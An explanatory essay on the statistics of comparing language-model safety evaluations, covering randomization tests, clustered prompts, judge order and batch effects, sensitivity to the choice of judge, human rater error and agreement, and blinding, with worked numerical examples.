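A test called a randomization test does not always rely on random assignment. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) used a "paired approximate randomization test" to compare models' answers to the same questions with and without grammatical errors. Every question appeared in both versions, so the test relies on exchangeability, not random assignment. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) states the exchangeability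 assumption explicitly. Its method samples several responses before and after a change, such as a switch to another model, then pools and reshuffles them. The test statistic measures how similar the responses are in meaning, so a rejection shows that the meaning changed but not that the responses became more harmful.

How the evaluator should reshuffle the labels depends on how widely the result is meant to apply. If each variant answered the same single prompt 1,000 times, and the judge flagged 80 answers from one and 50 from the other, shuffling the 2,000 labels would again give p = 0.0065. That p-value would be correct only for that prompt.

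*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, had four models answer each of 120 prompts five times. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258. For comparisons between groups of prompts, this gave a design effect of 5.9 and reduced the 2,400 answers to an effective 407. Applying the same correction to comparisons between models would have made them look less precise, when using the same prompts for every model had made them more precise by canceling out differences between prompts. The researchers therefore reshuffled the answers within each prompt, which is a sound test for these 120 prompts.

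To draw conclusions about new prompts, an evaluator has to treat whole prompts as the units. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 language models by the speed and efficiency of their code, uses both approaches. It shuffles the models' solutions to the same problem in the same programming language to test whether the models differ at all. When comparing pairs of models, it resamples whole problems, because results for one problem in several languages are correlated. One of its two competitions has only ten problems, so the pairwise tests there have little power.

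Prompts can also come in families. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 software deployment tasks from 14 families, where tasks in the same family share much of their structure. To compare two models, the study took the difference in their results on each task and flipped its sign at random, always flipping a whole family together. This gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible patterns. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which completed 75.0% of the tasks, was significantly better than the smaller Flash-Lite (p = 0.0015). It was not significantly better than Claude Sonnet 5, which completed 72.8%, or three fewer tasks (p = 0.59). Programs rather than a language model checked the results. Each model attempted each task only once, so the study does not measure how much a model's results vary between attempts.

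Ignoring such groups can make an inconclusive result look significant. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used *Autorubric*, an open-source system for grading with language models, to check whether showing a judge five examples improved its grading of chemistry answers. Of 819 grading decisions, 54 became correct and 32 became wrong. McNemar's test on these numbers would give p = 0.018. They did not use it because each student's answer contributed several decisions, and they treated the improvement as descriptive. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had a similar problem with repeated and reworded prompts. One set of 195 measurements came from 75 distinct prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their statistics use the larger number.

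Comparing many models adds more false positives. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and if none differed, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about four significant differences. *PerfArena* therefore applies a stricter threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired and clustered methods to any number of models with a single statistical model that includes the shared questions.

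### When chance decides only the order or the rater

Sometimes the responses already exist, and the evaluator randomizes only the order in which the judge reads them. Hemerik and Goeman point out that Fisher's tea experiment has this structure. The null hypothesis was that the lady's choices did not depend on the order of the cups. The test would have been valid even if she had favored the first four cups, because Fisher drew the order at random.

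In a comparison of A and B, the corresponding hypothesis is that the judge's label at each place in the order doesn't depend on which response is there. A judge that always gives the same text the same label will flag 80 of A's responses and 50 of B's in every order. The p-value of 0.0065 is then evidence only that the judge's labels depend on the responses. It does not show how the models would respond to other prompts, or even that they would respond the same way to these prompts again.

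Randomizing the rater is more useful. For each prompt, a coin toss could decide which of two raters reads A's response and which reads B's, so that strict raters don't mostly end up with one variant. Rejecting the null hypothesis then indicates that at least one rater's label depended on which response they read, but this conclusion still applies only to these raters and responses.

### One training run for each variant

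A developer deciding whether to release B needs to know how safe B is. A researcher testing whether a new training method makes models safer needs to know about all the models the method could produce. If each method produced only one model, the sample size for the second question is one per method, however many conversations the evaluator collects.

Suppose repeated runs of the same method produce models whose harm rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Two such runs would then differ by at least three points about 16% of the time.

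Testing the method requires several runs. If six random seeds are randomly assigned, three to each method, there are 20 possible assignments, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per method there are 70 possible assignments, as in the tea experiment, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least four runs of each method, which few developers could afford for a large model.

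Comparing many existing models does not fully solve the problem. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models and states that its results do not support causal claims about how models were trained. Having so few models can also make approximate tests unreliable. According to *GYROval*, tests that treat 11 to 20 models as the clusters produce false positives 8–12% of the time instead of 5%.

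### When one label affects the next

To save money, evaluators may put many responses into one request and have the judge label them in sequence. A response's label can then depend on the labels before it. Assigning one conversation to B instead of A could therefore change the next conversation's label, which statisticians call *interference*.

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals 200 times, each time in a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern, and Claude's decisions depended on its previous three.

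This kind of dependence would probably matter little in the running example. With effects as strong as Claude's, the judge would suppress roughly ten of the 130 flags. If the responses were in random order, the gap between A and B would shrink from 30 flags to about 28.

Differences between batches could matter much more. Li and Ding found that all three judges were stricter in some batches than in others. If safety labels varied as much, the steadier judges would flag about 12% of responses in a batch where they were one standard deviation more inclined to flag, compared with 6.5% in a typical batch. If the judge labelled the running example in batches of 30, each containing responses from only one variant, the design effect would be about 1.8 to 3.4, depending on the judge, and the correct p-value would be between about 0.04 and 0.14. Mixing both variants within every batch avoids most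 of this problem. Labelling each response in a separate request avoids all of it but costs more.

Li and Ding also warn that comparing average ratings can produce many false positives. They simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality but very different spreads. The usual comparison gave a false positive in 18% of experiments with 30 batches and 55% of those with 150. With a model that accounted for order and batch effects, the rate stayed close to 5%.

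This result is less alarming than it looks for a comparison of harm rates. Li and Ding measure quality on the log-odds scale, where equal averages can produce different acceptance rates. The usual comparison detected a real difference in acceptance rates, most of which would remain if the judge had no memory. The test's rejection would therefore not be a mistake for an evaluator who wants to know what share of responses the judge flags.

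### Significance can depend on the judge

Random assignment accounts for chance in who receives which variant, but not for the choice of judge. In another test with Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch compared two research assistants, Gemini DeepResearch and OpenAI DeepResearch, on 65 questions. The judges decided how many of the required points each answer covered.

| Judge | Gemini DeepResearch | OpenAI DeepResearch | p-value |
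|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.692 | 0.620 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.219 |

Both judges ranked Gemini's assistant higher, but the difference was statistically significant with only one of them. They estimated its lead at 7.2 and 3.9 points, and by a rough calculation, chance could account for the gap between those estimates. Reporting only one of the p-values would still be misleading.

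Even rewording the same judge's instructions can change the measured harm rate substantially. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions for a Claude Sonnet judge. The measured harm rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across six models, the average range was 13.4 percentage points, and rewording alone produced a range of 10.8 points. Using the same instructions for both variants cancels the part of this effect they share, but the size of the effect differed between models.

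Collecting more responses does not reduce this uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that ordinary confidence intervals become less reliable as the number of items grows, because they narrow while the variation due to judges and instructions stays the same. Developers should choose the judge and the wording of its instructions before seeing the results. If they tried five judges and reported whichever gave a significant difference, the false-alarm rate could approach 23%, although agreement among the judges would lower it.

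### Applying the warning accuracy to model comparisons

The warning accuracy comes from a method developed for clinical trials, and no published comparison of AI models appears to have used it. When it is applied to AI models, the result depends on how the evaluator assigned the variants. Heng and Shaw assume that a fixed number of units in each group receives the treatment and that every choice of those units is equally likely. The running example meets this condition when the evaluator randomly assigns individual conversations to the variants.

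Heng and Shaw also allow matched observational studies if the analyst assumes that assignment within each pair was effectively random. Evaluators could make a similar assumption and use the paired threshold of 99.45% when both variants answer the same prompts. If the models are deterministic and only those prompts matter, there is no significance test result for errors to reverse, so the threshold falls to 98.5%, the accuracy at which errors could erase the gap between the variants.

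The judge must be more accurate when users are randomized instead of conversations. If ρ is 0.05 in the example with 200 users, the design effect is 1.45 and the difference is still significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. It would no longer be significant if the judge had missed one harm in B's conversations with each of five users who had no flags. Four missed harms would be enough if they all came from one such user, and three if that user already had three flags. Fewer errors are needed when they fall on one user because they increase the differences between users, which the test counts as chance variation. The accuracy threshold therefore rises from 99.6% to at least 99.8%.

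Such concentrations are plausible because a judge that misreads one user's slang or specialist subject may do so in all of that user's conversations. Simulations that flip labels at random, like those in *XL-SafetyBench*, would rarely produce such concentrations.

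## Human raters as judges and as the reference standard

Auditors measure an automated judge's accuracy by comparing its labels with human ones, and the correction methods treat the human labels as true. But people also make mistakes and sometimes disagree about what counts as harmful. Their errors affect both the judge's measured accuracy and the corrected comparison between A and B.

### Agreement and accuracy

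Suppose a judge and a human rater each label 95% of responses correctly and err independently. Both label 90.25% correctly (0.95²) and both label 0.25% incorrectly (0.05²). Because the labels are yes-or-no, the two also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 90.5% of responses. An auditor who took the rater's labels as the truth would underestimate the judge's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and even a perfect judge would appear only 95% accurate.

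Shared errors can make the agreement rate between judge and rater higher than the accuracy of either. If both are wrong about the same 4% of responses, and each is wrong about another 1% alone, they agree on 98% of responses but each is only 95% accurate. This could happen if a calm, professional tone misled them both.

When harm is rare, a few rater mistakes can badly distort the judge's measured sensitivity. About 24 of variant B's 1,000 responses are truly harmful. A rater who misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would label about 32 responses harmful, about 22 of them correctly. A perfect judge would flag only those 22 of the rater's 32, so its measured sensitivity would be 69%.

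The rater's errors also remain in a corrected comparison, because an audit estimates the difference that raters would have found by reading everything. If this rater erred at the same rates on both variants, a true gap of 3.7 points would appear as about 3.3. If the rates differed, the corrected gap would still include the resulting bias.

These errors make it very hard to show that a judge meets the worst-case threshold of 99.6%. A judge's accuracy can be lower than its agreement with the reference by as much as the reference's own error rate, so the reference must be wrong about fewer than 0.4% of responses. Whenever two raters disagree, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on more than 16 of 2,000 responses (0.8%), their average error rate is therefore above 0.4%, and neither rater's labels can reliably show that a judge meets the threshold. Confirming directly that a rater's error rate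 is below 0.4% would require checking about 750 labels against known answers and finding no mistakes.

### How often raters agree

Researchers report either the raw share of matching labels or a measure that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two raters who each flag 6.5% of responses would agree 87.8% of the time by chance, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.59. If they each flagged half the responses, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both raw and chance-corrected agreement for this reason. Raw agreement is the relevant figure for an accuracy threshold, but it is a poor measure of whether raters can recognize rare harms.

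Raw agreement can also be high while kappa is low when nearly all the responses are harmful. In *MHSafeEval*, two experts checked 100 counseling conversations drawn from harmful categories. The automated judge agreed with them on 78% to 87% of the verdicts, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Even the raw figures may be too high, because they exclude 9 to 14 conversations on which an expert was neutral, and these were probably some of the hardest to judge.

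Even trained experts with a detailed standard disagree far too often for the worst-case threshold. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that allows for more than two raters, was 0.77, which is usually considered reliable. All three clinicians agreed on 75% of the ratings, and any two agreed on 83%. They chose from four possible ratings, which leaves more room for disagreement than a yes or no. But cases where one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm" alone made up 4.7% of the comparisons between two clinicians, almost six times the 0.8% limit.

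Agreement also depends on how clear the category of harm is. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gave human raters long written definitions, including one for harassment that ran to more than 300 lines. The table shows how often three raters failed to agree on 392 conversations from HarmBench. The last two columns are calculated from the first, assuming that the raters err independently and equally often.

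| Category | Not unanimous, per 1,000 | Implied error rate of each rater | Implied error rate of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Harassment | 43 | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 11.3% | 3.6% |

No single rater would be reliable enough to meet the 99.6% threshold, but a majority of three might be for the first two categories. However, the raters were labelling the user's intent, not the harmfulness of the response. HarmBench also has no hate-speech category, so most of those labels were probably easy. And if all three raters misread a conversation the same way, the error doesn't appear in the table.

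### OpenAI's comparison by clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists judged an updated GPT-5 against the older GPT-4o by reviewing more than 1,800 responses to challenging conversations.

| Topic | n | Reduction in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
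| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of verdicts. If every response had a right label, and the clinicians erred independently and equally often in both directions, each would be right about 82% to 87% of the time. If their error rates were also the same on both models, the true reductions would be larger than the reported ones. For example, raters who are 85% accurate would measure a fall from 40% to 20% as a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of a third instead of a half.

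In the worst case, the clinicians are not accurate enough to rule out label errors as the explanation for the result. OpenAI reports only relative reductions, but if the clinicians marked 40% of GPT-4o's responses as undesired, the gaps would be 16 to 21 percentage points, and ruling out label errors would take an accuracy of at least 90% to 92%. The result therefore depends on the clinicians having treated both models alike. OpenAI does not say whether they knew which model had written each response. It drew them from a network whose members also wrote ideal responses and advised on the research, so some raters may have helped define the behavior they were rating.

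OpenAI's automated evaluations also showed large improvements, such as a rise from 77% to 91% in the share of compliant responses on self-harm and suicide. But the baseline for these scores was an earlier GPT-5, not GPT-4o, so we can't use them to confirm the size of the clinicians' estimates. Some improvement is likely, since all three topics show a large reduction, but its size is uncertain.

### Careless errors and different standards

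The calculations so far assume that each response has one true label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons raters disagree: they misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, the written policy is ambiguous, or they hold different values. A rater is clearly wrong only in the first case.

Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They fitted simple rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters flagged conversations because the user had behaved harmfully, although the task was to judge only the model's response. Others objected when the model changed the subject or asked a follow-up question instead of refusing. The experts considered these responses safe, but the policy didn't settle the matter. Millennials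 were more likely than older raters to label a response unsafe if it kindly changed the subject after a claim that the Earth is flat. The rules describe patterns in the labels but can't prove why someone chose them, so an apparent misunderstanding may sometimes be deliberate.

When two models answer the same prompts, raters who flag a response because of the user's request will often flag both models' responses, which leaves the difference between their harm rates unchanged. Disagreement about deflection matters more if only one model deflects. Suppose B changes the subject in 5% of conversations where A would have refused. The table shows how many percentage points this adds to B's measured harm rate.

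| Share of raters who consider deflection harmful | One rater per response | Majority of three | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

These effects are large enough to create or erase the running example's three-point gap. A larger panel makes the result more stable, but it also gives the majority's standard more weight. The evaluator can instead choose and state a standard, or repeat the comparison under each plausible standard. If B is safer under all of them, the disagreement doesn't affect the comparison's conclusion.

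In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that three psychiatrists applied different standards when rating model responses. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists independently rated 360 responses from four models on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written them. Depending on the scale, differences between the responses accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in the ratings. On the scale for how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, and explained in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI deserved a high score. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

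Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that none of the experts holds, which is convincing for this scale. The low reliability of the harm ratings is harder to interpret. The psychiatrist with the highest harm scores averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, but the paper describes a 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another. Either way, those scores are bunched near one end of the scale, and such low variation can lower measured reliability, just as rare harms lower kappa.

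### Blinding

Raters who know which variant wrote a response may judge it by what they expect from that variant. Medical researchers have studied this by comparing trials with and without *blinding*, which means hiding who received which treatment. Wood, Egger and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials*, analyzed 146 meta-analyses with 1,346 trials. For subjective outcomes, odds ratios in unblinded trials were on average 0.75 times those in blinded trials (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.93), so treatments looked more effective without blinding. For objective outcomes the factor was 1.01, which is little sign of bias.

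In the running example, the odds of a flag are 50/950 for B and 80/920 for A, so the odds ratio is 0.61. If unblinded raters had produced these labels and exaggerated B's advantage by the same factor, blinded raters would have found an odds ratio of about 0.81. B would have about 66 harmful responses instead of 50, and the p-value would be about 0.2.

Wood and colleagues compared different trials, which may also have differed in other ways. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, avoided most of this problem by using 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratios by 36% on average. In the trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors typically disagreed about 28% of the treated patients and 16% of the others. Yet, as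 in the running example, a few errors favoring one side were enough to distort the comparison, since reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the exaggeration.

A later study by Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no such effect. It compared blinded and unblinded trials within 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes and found an average factor of 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) for unblinded assessors. They suggest that blinding may matter less than researchers believe, or that their method may have missed the effect, and they still recommend blinding. The study by Hróbjartsson and colleagues is the more direct test, but most of its trials concerned surgery or other procedures, so its 36% figure may not apply elsewhere. Hiding a model's name from raters takes almost no effort, so evaluators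 have little reason to risk bias by showing it.

Hiding the name may not be enough, because the response itself can reveal which variant wrote it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which the material being assessed revealed the treatment, for example when an X-ray showed the ceramic used. A rater who has read dozens of responses may recognize B by their length, their headings or the way it refuses. The evaluator can check for this by asking raters to guess the variant. In the running example, someone who guessed A for every flagged response and B for all the rest would be right only 51.5% of the time. If raters do much better than that, they are probably recognizing the style.

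Blinding removes only the effect of raters' beliefs about the variants. A rater who doesn't know which variant wrote a response can still react to its style, as automated judges do. The psychiatrist who wanted an explicit reminder would have favored any model that gave one.

Raters may also find one model's responses harder to judge than another's. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), alpha for harm ratings was 0.82 on GPT-4o's responses and 0.53 on Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Alpha tends to be lower when harm is rare, but harm was rare in both models' responses. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, an automated judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 on GPT-4o's conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. Part of this difference may come from the clinicians rather than the judge, because they were also most consistent on GPT-4o.

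Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had people rate responses from two generations of models to the same 726 adversarial prompts without knowing which model had answered. On prompts that included images, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 27.4% against GPT-5. But 17 people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. Unless enough of them rated both generations, the difference could come from stricter raters rather than less safe models. GPT-5 also refused less often, and refusals are probably the easiest responses to label correctly.

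### What better labelling can fix

A majority vote among several raters removes most independent errors. If each rater is 95% accurate, a majority of three is right 99.3% of the time and a majority of five 99.9%. Five raters could therefore meet the 99.6% threshold, but each would have to read all 2,000 responses in the running example, for a total of 10,000 readings. However, if 1% of the responses mislead every rater, no panel can be more than 99% accurate.

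A more accurate reference also makes the judge look better. A judge with 95% accuracy agrees with a single rater of the same accuracy on 90.5% of responses, but with a majority of three such raters on 94.3%. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns that a judge can therefore agree more closely with the experts' average than the experts do with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, the judge's agreement with the consensus was 0.81, and agreement among the clinicians was 0.77. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76.

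Adjudication requires less reading because two raters label everything and a third person decides only the cases on which they disagree. If the two raters are independent and each is 95% accurate, they will disagree on about 190 of the 2,000 responses. If the adjudicator is always right, the final labels are 99.75% accurate, because only the errors that both raters made remain. Like the raters, the adjudicator shouldn't know which variant produced the response. If the raters disagree about values, the final labels in those cases reflect the adjudicator's standard.

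Random order keeps drift in a rater's standard from favoring one variant, as it does with an automated judge. Bentley and colleagues hid the chatbots' names, but each clinician rated one chatbot's conversations at a time and could still form an overall impression of each chatbot. Mixing the variants and giving each rater equal numbers from both avoids this problem, but doesn't stop raters from reacting to style.

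A written standard can settle ambiguous cases if the raters follow it. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of the human raters disagreed with most of the automated ones. They found that people often chose only one category when several applied, or flagged alarming language without working through the rules. Three language models given the same standard were more consistent. They failed to agree on 84 conversations per 1,000 about non-violent crime, compared with 301 for the people. Berlin and Swanda suggest that people should decide what each category means, while models help write the standard and apply it. But the models' consistency doesn't prove that they are right, since they may share a misreading.

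Checking the raters' work can reveal careless errors if the check is large enough. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outside labelers had to pass a ten-example quiz, and the researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. With so few assignments reviewed, the true rate of agreement could be from about 88% to 99%. Labels with this much uncertainty are good enough to show that a judge is close to guessing, but not that it is 99.6% accurate.

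The evaluator should fix the standard, like the judge's instructions, before seeing any results. If B does something the standard doesn't cover, such as deflecting where A refused, someone who doesn't know which variant produced the response should decide how to label it. The raters can then apply that decision to both variants' responses, including those they have already labelled.
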